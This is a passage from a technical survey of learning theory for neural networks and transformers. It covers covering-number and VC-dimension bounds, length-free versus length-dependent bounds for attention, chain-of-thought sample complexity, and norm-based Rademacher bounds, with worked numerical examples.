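Counting bits also makes the softmax argument unnecessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set, on tasks that some network in the class solves without error. In its bound for ERM, n is of order (Ld² + Sd)/ε, where S is the vocabulary size and the constant includes the logarithm of the number of values each weight can take. This is the earlier formula for finite classes with a perfect network, and T does not appear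 because the parameter count does not depend on it.

### A cover for every length at once

Furuya and colleagues give the most explicit cover for real-valued weights. Their network has one causal attention layer with H heads, each with k = 1, followed by one feedforward network with a single hidden layer. W is the total parameter budget and counts every matrix entry and every bias, including zeros. The entries of the attention matrices lie between −1 and 1, and those of the feedforward network between −(W + 1) and W + 1. The token coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, and the network's output is clipped to norm 1. For a network with d′ output values per token, Furuya and colleagues prove that

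metric entropy ≤ 2 ln W + W · ln(1 + 160 · √d′ · W⁹/ε)

The term 2 ln W accounts for the choice of the number of heads H and the number of hidden neurons, which have at most W² combinations. The ninth power of W comes from tracking how a change of size h in every weight affects the output. With r numbers per token inside the network, each query, key and value changes by at most rh and each score by at most 2r²h. The softmax inequality limits the change in a head's average to (r + 4r³)h. Summing over the heads gives at most 6W⁴h, because H and r are both at most W. The feedforward network raises this to about 40W⁸h for each output value, and the range of the weights contributes the last factor of W.

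For W = 10,000, d′ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the entropy is about 903,000 nats, whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten million. That is 90 nats per weight, 83 of which come from the factor W⁹. The bound is loose because it allows for 10,000 heads, which a network with 10,000 parameters cannot have. A network with 30 heads, 172 hidden neurons and tokens of a single number each has 9,981 parameters, and repeating the calculation with these sizes gives about 500,000 nats.

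Covers for softmax transformers do not always avoid the length. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, bound the metric entropy of theirs by

W · ln(1,224,256 · T⁴ · D²² · β²⁶/ε)

where D is the number of values per token inside the network and β is the largest weight. With D = 5, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is 139 for a thousand tokens and 167 for a million, an increase of 20 per cent. Their network adds up the outputs of T + 2 heads and reads its answer from all T positions with a linear function. Neither sum is an average, so its sensitivity can grow with T.

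The number of heads also affects the parameter count W. In Shi and Liao's problem, the input is a single point with a few coordinates, which goes into the first token. The other T − 1 tokens are working space, and T has to grow as the required accuracy becomes finer. The number of heads grows with T, so W grows in proportion to T. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, with at least 3T heads, to predict solutions of differential equations. In both constructions, length has a far larger effect through W than through the term inside the logarithm.

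Similarly, the weight-norm bound in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) contains ln T, and *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) removed this dependence on sequence length.

### What the length-free cover guarantees

The entropy bound limits only the estimation error, but Furuya and colleagues also prove a guarantee that includes the approximation error. The learner sees n independent sequences of any lengths, with a target at every position that depends on the tokens so far, and minimises the squared error. The training loss of each sequence is an average over its positions, so long sequences do not count for more than short ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared error of the clipped predictions is at most

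C · [ (ln ln W / ln W)^(2β/(d+2)) + (W ln(CWn) + ln(2/δ))/n ] + 2ρ

β now measures the smoothness of the target, ρ is how far the training loss is above its minimum, and C depends only on β and the numbers of input and output values per token. The second term is the estimation error at the fast rate. Neither this term nor C depends on the sequence lengths.

The first term is the approximation error, and it shrinks very slowly. With W = √n, the typical error, which is the square root of the bound, falls as (ln ln n / ln n)^(β/(d+2)). For d = 1 and β = 1, increasing n from a million to a trillion lowers this expression by only 14 per cent, and halving it from its value at a million would take about 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. The estimation term is already small at n = 1,000,000 and W = 1,000, where W ln(Wn)/n is 0.02. The approximation error shrinks slowly because the target may depend on the whole history,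 which has no fixed number of coordinates, and a network of limited size captures such a dependence only roughly. Yan and colleagues obtain errors that fall as a power of n by assuming that the inputs come from a family with few degrees of freedom, such as initial conditions determined by a few physical parameters.

Learning guarantees need a stronger restriction on the target function than continuity, as Furuya and colleagues show with sequences of length one. In their example, there are 2n possible tokens, each with a random label of −1 or 1, and the learner sees n examples. A test token is absent from the training set at least half of the time, and no learner can predict an absent token's label better than chance. Every such assignment of labels extends to a continuous function, so the target can still be continuous.

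The theorem also assumes that tokens follow a regular path, meaning that tokens close together relative to the sequence length must have similar values. A longer sequence then samples the same signal more finely over the same period. Temperature readings plausibly behave this way, but words do not, because adding a word extends the text instead of sampling it more finely.

To test the assumption, Furuya and colleagues measured the largest jump between tokens a given distance apart and fitted the result to a power of the distance. For closely spaced patches of weather measurements, embedded as vectors by a pretrained time-series model, the exponent was 0.335, so halving the distance reduces the largest jump by about 21 per cent. Shuffling the measurements reduced the exponent to 0.005. For Wikipedia text, embedded by the language model BigBird, the exponent was 0.012, so halving the distance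 changes the largest jump by less than 1 per cent.

Text therefore does not satisfy the assumption in this test, but the entropy bound still holds because the proof of the cover uses only the limits on the weights and token coordinates. Regularity matters only for the approximation error.

### Predicting the next word

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, treat text directly and allow deep transformers. Their training set has n independent documents, and the network learns to predict the last token of each from the T tokens before it. Let m be the width and ℓ the depth of each feedforward network, and let β be the limit on individual weights. They bound the metric entropy by

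(2Sd + 4HLd² + 3Lℓm²) · ln(3 + (6H)^(10L²) · (β(m + 1))^(38L²ℓ) · β/ε)

The first bracket is roughly the parameter count. Its first term comes from two tables, one that turns each of the S possible tokens into d numbers and one that turns the final d numbers into a score for every token. With S = 50,000 and d = 768, the two tables have 76.8 million entries, while twelve of the layers described earlier have 85 million weights. The vocabulary therefore accounts for almost half of W, and W does not depend on the length of the documents. Kong and colleagues note that an earlier covering bound for softmax transformers had an additional factor of ln T.

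Depth enters the logarithm as L² (right column of the table above). For twelve layers with twelve heads each, d = 768, m = 3,072, ℓ = 1 and weights of at most 1, the logarithm is about 50,000, more than 2,000 times the maximum for a weight stored in 32 bits. The theorem shows how the entropy depends on T and S, but it is useless as a numerical estimate for a network of this size.

For the rest of the guarantee, Kong and colleagues model text as the combination of two influences. One is a linguistic function of the last few tokens, the same for all documents, and the other is a context function that varies from document to document. The network has to infer the context from the document itself, a simple case of in-context learning. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk is at most the sum of four terms:

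- S/n, for learning the token tables
- a power of 1/n, for learning the linguistic function
- a power of 1/T, for inferring the context
- a power of 1/S, because the tokens are a finite set of points and the model assumes smooth functions

Longer documents improve this bound. Suppose the context function has the highest smoothness the theorem uses, depends only on the last token, and represents each token by three numbers. The third term is then of order 1/√T, so making documents a hundred times as long reduces it tenfold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 million documents, the first term is 0.005.

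The model allows only moderate differences between the probabilities of possible next words, but in real text most words are practically impossible at any point. Kong and colleagues describe the model as a starting point for analysing how transformers learn context rather than a way of generating text.

An earlier bound already did not depend on sequence length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, considered transformers that use all tokens at once, such as BERT, and assumed that each token carries its own position, so that the order of the list is irrelevant. They proved that the estimation error of one attention layer is at most of order D²/√n, where D is the largest dimension in the network, times the square roots of logarithms of weight and input sizes. The number of weights is of order D², so the usual slow rate would give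 D/√n. Their bound therefore requires D² times as many examples for the same error, or 4,096 times as many for D = 64. They also showed that, in their setting, softmax attention approximates the ideal predictor better as the number of tokens grows, while their bound on the estimation error does not grow.

### Where the length returns

The argument for softmax relies on the output being an average of the values. Linear attention, in its plainest form, uses the scores as attention weights without normalising them. If every score changes by τ, the output can then change by Tτ times the largest value. For one layer, this multiplies Λ by T and adds ln T to each parameter's contribution to the bound. ln T is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million.

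Depth makes this worse because each token enters the output through a query, a key and a value. Tokens g times as large can therefore produce an output g³ times as large, and the sum contributes another factor of T. The output can grow as T after one layer, T⁴ after two and T¹³ after three, so with three layers the logarithmic term in the bound is 13 ln T instead of ln T. Dividing each sum by T turns it back into an average and removes this growth.

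Encoding position can make the bound depend on T again. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens it averages, so a transformer needs some information about position. Transformers often use a learned table with a separate vector for each position, which has T · d parameters. For d = 768 and T = 1,024, that is 786,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of the twelve-layer network with its vocabulary tables. For a million positions it is 768 million, nearly five times the rest of the network, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

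Fixed positional encodings have no trainable parameters. Kong and colleagues use sine and cosine waves of many frequencies, and Furuya and colleagues append the number i/T to token i. Another parameter-free method lets position affect only the attention scores, but this limits what the network can compute. For example, the network cannot output i/T at each position i when all tokens are equal, because a weighted average of equal values is the same whatever the scores. Furuya and colleagues prove that the worst error on this task is at least 1/2, even if the network knows T.

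Attention also has to select the right tokens, which becomes harder in longer sequences if the scores cannot grow. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, one token among a thousand can receive a weight of at most about 0.007. To give one token a weight of 0.9, its score must exceed the others by about 9.1 for a thousand tokens and by 16 for a million. The required weight radius therefore grows with ln T, but in a shallow network this adds only a term of order ln ln T to the logarithm. The smooth targets of Furuya and colleagues do not need such concentrated weights, and their networks can keep all scores between −√2 and √2.

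Kong and colleagues do need it, because their network has to pick out the most recent tokens. Their theorem requires the limit on the weights to be at least 9(ln T)², which is about 430 for a thousand tokens and 1,720 for a million. Without waves of many frequencies, the weights would have to grow as a power of T. The theorem also requires d to be at least 8 ln T and the feedforward width to be at least some small power of T. So although the entropy of a fixed class does not depend on T, the class their theorem needs grows with T.

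Like the earlier bounds, these guarantees hold only for the training distribution, including its distribution of lengths, so a network trained on short documents has no guarantee on long ones. Furuya and colleagues show that if no token history is more than κ times as likely in the new data as in the training data, the expected squared error rises by at most a factor of κ. If the new data contains histories longer than any in the training data, no κ satisfies this condition.

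In their finite-precision setting, where the network has no information about position, Henry and colleagues prove that if two transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. This holds because rounding leaves only finitely many changes that further tokens can make to the network's internal state, and no change can be undone. C depends on the precision, the size of the two networks and the size of the alphabet, and it can be very large.

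For n training strings of length T, with letters drawn uniformly from an alphabet of S, they show that the error on longer strings is at most of order W/(n · q). Here q is the probability that at least C of T independent draws succeed, when each succeeds with probability 1/S. For two letters and C = 15, q is 1/32,768 at length 15 and 0.57 at length 30, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 19,000. Below length 15, q is zero and the bound gives no guarantee for any n. Well above length 30, q is close to one, so making the strings longer barely lowers the bound, and lowering it further requires more strings.

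## Networks with unlimited weights

The covering argument requires a finite weight radius R. When the weights can be any real numbers, the parameter count still limits the number of examples needed for some networks, but in others a single parameter can fit any set of labels. The outcome depends mainly on the activation function, and the VC dimension is the usual measure of it.

### VC dimension

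A network can classify inputs by labelling each one + or − according to the sign of its output. A class of networks shatters a set of n inputs if, for each of the 2^n possible labellings, the class contains a network that produces that labelling. The VC dimension V of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. V is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

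For linear classifiers, V equals the parameter count. A linear classifier on d input numbers has d weights and a bias, and Czech Technical University's *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar* (2025) gives a short proof that V = d + 1. A linear classifier can give any labels to the all-zero input and the d inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each weight equals the label (+1 or −1) of the input whose 1 it multiplies, and the bias equals half the label of the all-zero input. Any d + 2 inputs include one whose label is forced by some labelling of the others.

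If V is finite, a class produces at most (en/V)^V label patterns on n inputs, for n larger than V. For V = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 10²⁴ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible patterns. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia use the fact that even an infinite class of classifiers has only finitely many patterns on a given sample. The logarithm of their number, at most V · ln(en/V), can then replace ln |H| in the formula for finite classes.

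If some network in the class labels every input correctly, the number of examples needed for an error of ε is at least a constant times V/ε and at most a constant times V · ln(1/ε)/ε, plus a term for the failure probability, where V is the VC dimension of the class. If no network is perfect, coming within ε of the best network's error takes on the order of V/ε² examples. Since these are lower as well as upper bounds, V determines the worst-case sample complexity up to constant and logarithmic factors.

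The lower bound comes from a distribution in which most inputs in a shattered set of size V are rare. One input has probability 1 − 4ε, the others share the remaining 4ε equally, and all labels are chosen by coin flips. With at most (V − 1)/(16ε) examples, each rare input is missing from the sample with probability at least 3/4, in which case the learner can only guess its label. The expected error is therefore at least 4ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 1.5ε. With noisy labels, the learner must also work out which label is slightly more common at each input, which takes about 1/ε² observations of that input.

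### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

The classifier sign(sin(θx)) has a single parameter θ and an infinite VC dimension. The proof in LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* (LORIA is a computer science laboratory in Nancy) uses the inputs x₁ = 2π/10, x₂ = 2π/100, x₃ = 2π/1,000 and so on. For any choice of labels, let

θ = ½ · (1 + the sum of 10^i over all i for which x_i has the label −)

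The sine of πz is positive if the whole part of z is even and negative if it is odd. For input x_j, z is 10^(−j) plus the sum of 10^(i−j) over the same i. Terms with i > j are multiples of ten, so they do not affect whether the whole part is even. The term with i = j is 1, and it is present exactly when x_j has the label −. The remaining terms add up to less than 0.22, so they do not change the whole part. For three inputs with labels −, + and −, θ is 505.5 and the values of z are 101.1, 10.11 and 1.011, so all three signs are right.

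Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan proved the stronger result that sin(θx) can come arbitrarily close to any chosen values between −1 and 1, not only match their signs. This works at any inputs between 0 and 1 that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are zero.

In LORIA's construction each label occupies one digit of θ, so 20 labels can require a θ of about 5.6 × 10¹⁹. Bounding θ and x makes the VC dimension finite. Let θ lie between 0 and R and x between 0 and 2π. As θ rises from 0 to R, the label of each input changes at most 2R times, so n inputs have at most 4Rn + 2 label patterns, including those at the exact points of change. Shattering n inputs requires 2^n patterns, so the VC dimension is at most 15 when R = 1,000, and it grows only as the logarithm of R.

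The limits on θ and x also restore a finite cover. If θ changes by η, sin(θx) changes by at most 2πη, so a grid of πR/ε + 1 values of θ covers the class. For R = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy is at most 10.4. Both limits are necessary. A limit on x alone does not help, because LORIA's inputs already lie between 0 and 2π. A limit on θ alone does not help either, because inputs 10^n times as large would give the same products θx with θ below 1.

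### Why ReLU networks have a finite VC dimension

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) sharpened an argument from the 1990s that bounds V by counting regions of weight space. The argument holds n inputs fixed and treats the W weights as variables. The signal entering a first-layer neuron is then a linear function of that neuron's weights. ReLU passes the signal on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the first layer has k neurons, the signs of kn signals determine which first-layer outputs are zero across all n inputs. These signs divide weight space into regions, and within each region every first-layer output is either zero or a fixed linear function of the weights.

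The next layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its incoming signals are polynomials of degree 2 within each region. Their signs divide the regions further. Each additional layer raises the degree by one. At the end, every ReLU choice is fixed within each region, and the network's outputs on the n inputs are n polynomials of degree at most L.

The remaining question is how many regions there can be. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 states that m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with m at least W, have no more than

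2 · (2emD/W)^W

sign patterns. With a single variable, the reason is the same as for the sine. The m polynomials have at most mD roots in total, so they cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals. With W variables, the number of patterns grows as the W-th power of m instead of as 2^m.

Multiplying the counts for all the layers gives at most (4enL)^S label patterns. Here S adds up, over all layers, the number of weights in that layer and the ones before it, so S is at most WL. If the network shatters the n inputs, then 2^n ≤ (4enL)^(WL), or

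n ≤ WL · log₂(4enL)

The left side grows faster than the right, so n is at most of order WL log W. A weight near the input appears in the polynomials of every later layer, so it counts up to L times in S, while a weight in the last layer counts once.

For the network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 1,201 parameters, S is 2,301 and the explicit version of the bound gives V ≤ 30,600, or about 25 per parameter. By the earlier bit count, the same network can shatter at most 19,216 inputs with 16-bit weights and 38,432 with 32-bit weights. The bound for unlimited real weights is therefore about the same as the bit-count bound for 25-bit weights.

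Limiting the weights would not reduce this VC dimension, because multiplying every weight by a small positive number c, and every bias in layer i by c^i, multiplies the output by c^L and leaves its sign unchanged. A weight limit improves a bound only if the loss changes gradually with the output, as the covering argument assumed, whereas the VC dimension describes the loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, the corresponding measure is the pseudodimension, the largest number of inputs at which the outputs can lie above or below chosen thresholds in every combination. For a network of fixed layout with a linear output, the pseudodimension equals V.

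### How V depends on the activation function

The factor L in the ReLU bound is necessary, as shown by networks that store many labels in the binary digits of a few weights. The input selects one of q stored numbers and one of its b digits. The first layer picks out the number, and the later layers read its digits in turn, removing the leading digit and shifting the rest up. The stored numbers can be chosen so that the network returns any label for each of the qb combinations. In one version of the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, a network with 53 layers and 1,322 parameters stores 1,000 numbers of ten digits and shatters 10,000 inputs. By the argument about rare inputs, 6,000 examples are too few to guarantee an error of 0.1 for every task that some network of this layout solves perfectly.

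Reading several digits at a time gives a lower bound of order WL log(W/L), and Bartlett and colleagues proved that refining this method can improve the bound by at most a constant factor. The table lists the best bounds for several activations, omitting constants. U is the number of neurons, and the lower bounds hold for suitably chosen layouts.

| Activation | V at least | V at most |
|---|---|---|
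| Threshold (output 0 or 1) | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W |
| Sigmoid | W² | W²U² |
| Sine | infinite | infinite |

Depth has no effect for threshold networks because their neurons output only zeros and ones. These outputs are constant within a region, so the next layer's signals depend only on its own weights, and each weight counts once. The same explicit bound for the 1,201-parameter network is 16,000 instead of 30,600. Maass's *Neural nets with superlinear VC-dimension* proves the matching lower bound for every depth from three up, even when the inputs are only zeros and ones. With piecewise quadratic activations, the degree of the polynomials doubles at each layer, and the logarithm of 2^L gives the extra factor of L.

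Warren's theorem does not apply to the sigmoid, because e^(−x) is not a polynomial. *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) instead uses a theorem by Askold Khovanskii on equations that combine polynomials and exponentials. If the equations contain q different exponentials, their solutions form at most about 2^(q²/2) separate pieces, ignoring smaller factors. The proof considers up to W inputs at once and needs one exponential per neuron for each input, so q is at most WU and the bound on V is of order (WU)². Since U can be nearly as large as W, the bound grows as W⁴ in the worst case. For the network with 1,201 parameters, its leading term is about 15 billion, roughly 500,000 times the ReLU bound.

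Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, proved the lower bound of order W² using a deep network that extracts digits from its weights. A sigmoid neuron can approximate a threshold if its incoming weights are very large, and a linear function if they are very small. The same proof works for any S-shaped activation that is not flat everywhere. However, Karpinski and Macintyre mention smooth increasing activations for which the VC dimension is infinite.

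Other evidence suggests that the fourth power is pessimistic. A two-layer sigmoid network whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range has a VC dimension of order W up to logarithms, according to *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025). The gap in the general case has also weakened lower bounds on network size. Until recently, the best lower bound for a sigmoid network of fixed depth with unlimited weights that looks up one of N stored bits was N^(1/4) neurons, which follows from Karpinski and Macintyre's fourth power. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) raised this to order N/log N for two layers. It also proved that a two-layer sigmoid network with s neurons and N inputs, each zero or one, never needs weights larger than 2^(c·sN·log(sN)), for some constant c.

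### Transformers with hard attention

In a transformer, weight sharing keeps W fixed as the input length T grows, but the T tokens give the network more comparisons to make. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied networks with hard attention, in which each query takes the value of the highest-scoring token, or the average value if several tie. Softmax attention approaches hard attention as the scores become very large. Their transformers have ReLU feedforward layers, any number of heads, a fixed positional encoding and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in practice. The weights can be any real numbers. For classifiers that read one label from the last position, they proved that

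V is at most of order WL · log(TW)

The proof extends the region argument. Queries and keys are polynomials in the weights within each region, so scores are too. The signs of the differences between all pairs of scores determine which token has the highest score. The i-th position can attend to i tokens, so it has i(i − 1)/2 pairs. Over all T positions, there are about T³/6 comparisons for each head and each sequence, or 167 million for a thousand tokens. With n sequences and at most order W heads, there are of order nWT³ polynomials per layer.

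Once the signs of these polynomials are fixed, including ties, the attention weights are constants. Each head's output is then a fixed average of value vectors and remains a polynomial, so the argument can continue to the next layer. In Warren's theorem, the number of polynomials is raised to the power W, so taking the logarithm turns T³ into 3W · log T per layer. Over L layers this gives a bound of order WL · log T, and the cube affects only the constant. With gated ReLU units, which multiply two signals, the degree grows exponentially with depth and the bound becomes WL² · log T, apart from smaller logarithms.

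*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* gave an earlier lower bound that grows as log T for a fixed number of parameters. This left open whether log T is added to the parameter-counting term or multiplies it. Yang and colleagues showed that log T multiplies the term, with a construction that uses the sequence as a table of labels.

Suppose T = 9, so that eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, precede the final token. The binary digits of each position number represent one of the eight ways to label three inputs. To give the inputs the labels 1, 0 and 1, the network retrieves position 5, because 5 = 1 + 0·2 + 1·4. At every position, each input contains a different binary digit of the position number, so retrieving position 5 gives each input its own label. In general, one address selects the labels of about log₂ T inputs.

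To find an address r, the network gives each position t the score 2rt − t², computed from the features t and −t². This score equals r² − (t − r)², so it is largest at the whole number nearest to r. One weight can hold a list of L addresses as digits in base 2T. For addresses 5 and 2 with T = 9, the stored value is 5 + 2/18 ≈ 5.11. The first layer rounds it to 5 and retrieves that position. The feedforward network then subtracts 5 and multiplies by 18, which leaves 2 for the next layer. Another part of the network keeps only the label from the layer that the input specifies.

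With about W such weights, the network shatters on the order of WL · log T inputs. Together with the lower bound for ReLU networks, this gives a lower bound of order WL · log(TW/L), which nearly matches the upper bound. For T = 1,025, twelve layers and 10,000 stored numbers, the network shatters 1.2 million inputs, or 120 per stored number. Each stored number then needs 132 bits, about four times as many as a 32-bit weight.

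### Learning from chains of thought

Language models often generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Suppose a transformer reads T tokens and then generates T′ more, one at a time, and only the last token counts as the answer. The training data are n inputs with their complete chains, and some network in the class produces all these chains. In teacher forcing, the learner fits a network to predict each token of a chain from the true tokens before it. The idealised version picks any network that predicts every token in the training chains correctly.

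Yang and colleagues proved that, if the vocabulary is no larger than a power of W, this method needs on the order of WL · log((T + T′)W)/ε examples to reach an error of ε on the answers, up to a factor of ln(1/ε). In the proof, they define the trace shattering dimension, the VC dimension of the yes-or-no question of whether a network reproduces a given chain exactly. Since n chains contain nT′ prefixes, the region argument applies with nT′ in place of n, so T′ appears only inside the logarithm. A network that reproduces the whole chain also gives the right answer, so a small error on chains implies a small error on answers. A general theorem from 2025 would have added a factor of log T′.

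A learner could in principle use the chains more effectively than by matching every token. To rule out a large gain from doing so, Yang and colleagues used the answer shattering dimension, the largest number of inputs whose answers can vary freely while the rest of each chain stays the same. For such inputs, the rest of the chains contains no information about the answer to an unseen input, so the argument about rare inputs applies.

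Their transformers first write out a table of all binary strings of a given length. At the last step only, a number stored in the weights selects a row, and the input determines which digit of that row is the answer. A table with 1,024 rows of ten digits takes about 11,000 tokens and lets the transformer give any combination of answers on ten inputs. Repeating the lookup over L layers with about W stored numbers gives a lower bound of order WL · log(T + T′)/ε for every learning method that uses these data. Adding the ReLU lower bound changes the logarithm to log((T + T′)W/L).

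In the worst case, then, supervising T′ tokens per example does not reduce the required n by a factor of T′, and no method improves much on teacher forcing. The result does not show how much the chains help, because the sample complexity of learning from the answers alone is still an open problem. It also does not account for the computing time needed to find a network that fits.

### Softmax attention

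Softmax contains exponentials, so Warren's theorem no longer applies. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Karpinski and Macintyre's method instead. They proved that for any fixed architecture with softmax attention and any number of layers, V is at most of order T⁴, with a constant that depends on the architecture. The theorem allows layer normalisation and does not limit the size of the weights or the tokens.

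The fourth power comes from the number of scores, since each head computes T² of them. The proof introduces new variables so that each exponential has a linear exponent. Khovanskii's theorem then contributes the square of the number of exponentials, which is of order T⁴ when W and L are fixed. Splitting the ReLU choices into cases adds only a term of order T. The margin between training and expected error is of order T²/√n, up to logarithms, so for a thousand tokens it stays above 1 until n reaches about 10¹², even if the constant is 1.

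Dooley and colleagues also give a lower bound of order T, which depends on letting the positional encoding vary. Their transformer computes any function of T binary digits that depends only on how many of them are ones. The learned weights are the same for all such functions, but the positional encoding changes. One of its coordinates at position i holds the label for strings with i ones, so the network looks up the label in a table of T freely chosen entries. With one string for each number of ones from 1 to T, the class shatters T inputs.

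This lower bound is therefore not evidence that V grows linearly with T when the positional encoding is fixed. A table that varies freely adds parameters in proportion to T, as learned position vectors do. With these extra parameters, the proof of the upper bound would give T⁶ instead of T⁴, the exponent that Dooley and colleagues also obtain when they treat input tokens as parameters of a trained network. For fixed positions, the retrieval construction of Yang and colleagues provides a lower bound. Each lookup in that construction has a single highest score, and softmax can approximate hard attention arbitrarily closely on a finite set of inputs if the scores are large enough. With unlimited weights, V is therefore at least of order WL · log(TW/L) for softmax too. At fixed W and L, the lower bound grows as log T and the upper bound as T⁴. Recurrent networks with sigmoid activation, by contrast,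 have a lower bound of order W · T.

Dooley and colleagues derived limits on what softmax transformers can compute. On inputs of length T, the functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs have a VC dimension of order T⁵. A transformer of fixed size has a VC dimension of at most order T⁴, so on long enough inputs it cannot represent some of these functions with any weights. No fixed transformer can read digits of a real-valued input far beyond the T⁴-th either, even with exact arithmetic.

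### Length-free bounds and these constructions

The covers described earlier for transformers with bounded weights do not depend on T, yet Yang and colleagues proved that a dependence on log T is unavoidable. The two results are compatible because the retrieval construction uses quantities that grow with T. The position features reach T², the stored addresses reach T, and each layer multiplies the rest of its address by 2T.

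Dividing the features by T² would keep the tokens bounded. This would not affect hard attention, which depends only on the order of the scores. With softmax, however, the scores of neighbouring positions would differ by only about 1/T² before any scaling by the weights, or one millionth for T = 1,000. A position gets 90 per cent of the attention only if its score exceeds its neighbours' by about 2.9, so the weights would have to multiply the scores by nearly 3 million. A transformer with a fixed weight limit therefore cannot single out one position in this way once the sequence is long enough.

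If the weight limit instead grows as a power of T and the token norms stay bounded, each weight contributes a term of order L · ln T to the covering bound, so the entropy grows as WL · ln T, as V does for hard attention. Both approaches therefore give a logarithmic dependence on length when the network must be able to address each position separately.

The length-free covers also do not bound V itself, because two networks count as the same in a cover if their outputs differ by less than ε, even when those outputs have opposite signs.

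For softmax, the bound of order T⁴ is tighter than the covering bound only if the weights are extremely large. With a million parameters, ten layers, a thousand tokens and a constant of 1 in the T⁴ bound, the logarithm of the weight size would have to exceed about 100,000. Weights stored in 32 bits cannot be that large. For them, the earlier bit count limits V to 32W at any input length, which is about 5 billion for the twelve-layer network with its vocabulary tables.

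## Bounds based on weight size and rank

A parameter-counting bound gives no guarantee until n is larger than W. A norm-based bound depends instead on powers of the weight norms, and depends on W only logarithmically or not at all. It can therefore give a guarantee for a network with more weights than examples if the weights are small enough.

### Rademacher complexity

Most norm-based bounds measure how well a class of functions can follow random signs. For each of the n inputs, toss a fair coin to get a sign ξᵢ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average, over the coin tosses, of the largest value that any f in the class gives to

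(1/n) · [ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξₙf(xₙ)]

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the n inputs has complexity 1.

To connect this with learning, put the losses in place of the outputs f(xᵢ). The signs split the sample at random into two parts, and the sum compares the total loss on one part with the total loss on the other. If no network does much better on one part than on the other, no network's training loss is likely to be far below its expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, every network in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

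E(f) ≤ Eₙ(f) + 2 · Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, averaged over samples. If the loss never changes by more than the prediction does, Rad is at most the complexity of the network outputs themselves.

### Linear predictors in any dimension

Take the predictors f(x) = w · x with ‖w‖ at most R and inputs of norm at most B. For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the vector ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ, so the largest value of the sum is R/n times the length of that vector. Its squared length consists of the n squared norms ‖xᵢ‖² and cross terms such as ξ₁ξ₂(x₁ · x₂), which average to zero. The average length is therefore at most B√n, and

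Rad ≤ RB / √n

The bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates. With R = 10, B = 1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, 54,000 examples suffice for an excess risk of 0.1, whether the input has a hundred coordinates or a hundred million. However, the bound depends strongly on the norm. Doubling R raises the number of examples to 187,000, whereas in a parameter-counting bound it adds at most 0.69 to the entropy per weight.

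Doubling all of a classifier's outputs changes its norm but not its error rate, so the norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out. The usual scale is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The proofs replace the error rate with a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 as the margin rises to some level γ. This loss changes by up to 1/γ per unit of margin, so the bound for a linear classifier is of order RB/(γ√n).

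### Maurey's sparsification argument

Covering numbers give the same kind of bound, through a lemma of Bernard Maurey that Tong Zhang applied to linear predictors in 2002. Let w be a vector of d weights whose absolute values add up to 1. Draw coordinate i with probability |wᵢ|, and write down the vector with the sign of wᵢ in that position and zeros elsewhere. Do this k times independently and average the k vectors.

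The average equals w in expectation, and its mean squared distance from w is at most 1/k. At least one possible outcome must do as well as the mean, so some outcome lies within 1/√k of w. Every outcome has at most k nonzero entries, all of them multiples of 1/k, and there are at most (2d)^k outcomes. Choosing k = 1/ε² gives a cover. If the absolute values add up to at most a, and one allows the zero vector as a further draw, then up to rounding

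metric entropy ≤ (a²/ε²) · ln(2d + 1)

For a = 1, a million weights and ε = 0.1, the cover consists of averages of 100 draws and its entropy is about 1,450, compared with about 3 million from the volume argument. But as ε shrinks, 1/ε² grows much faster than ln(1/ε), so the volume argument gives the smaller cover below ε = 0.0014.

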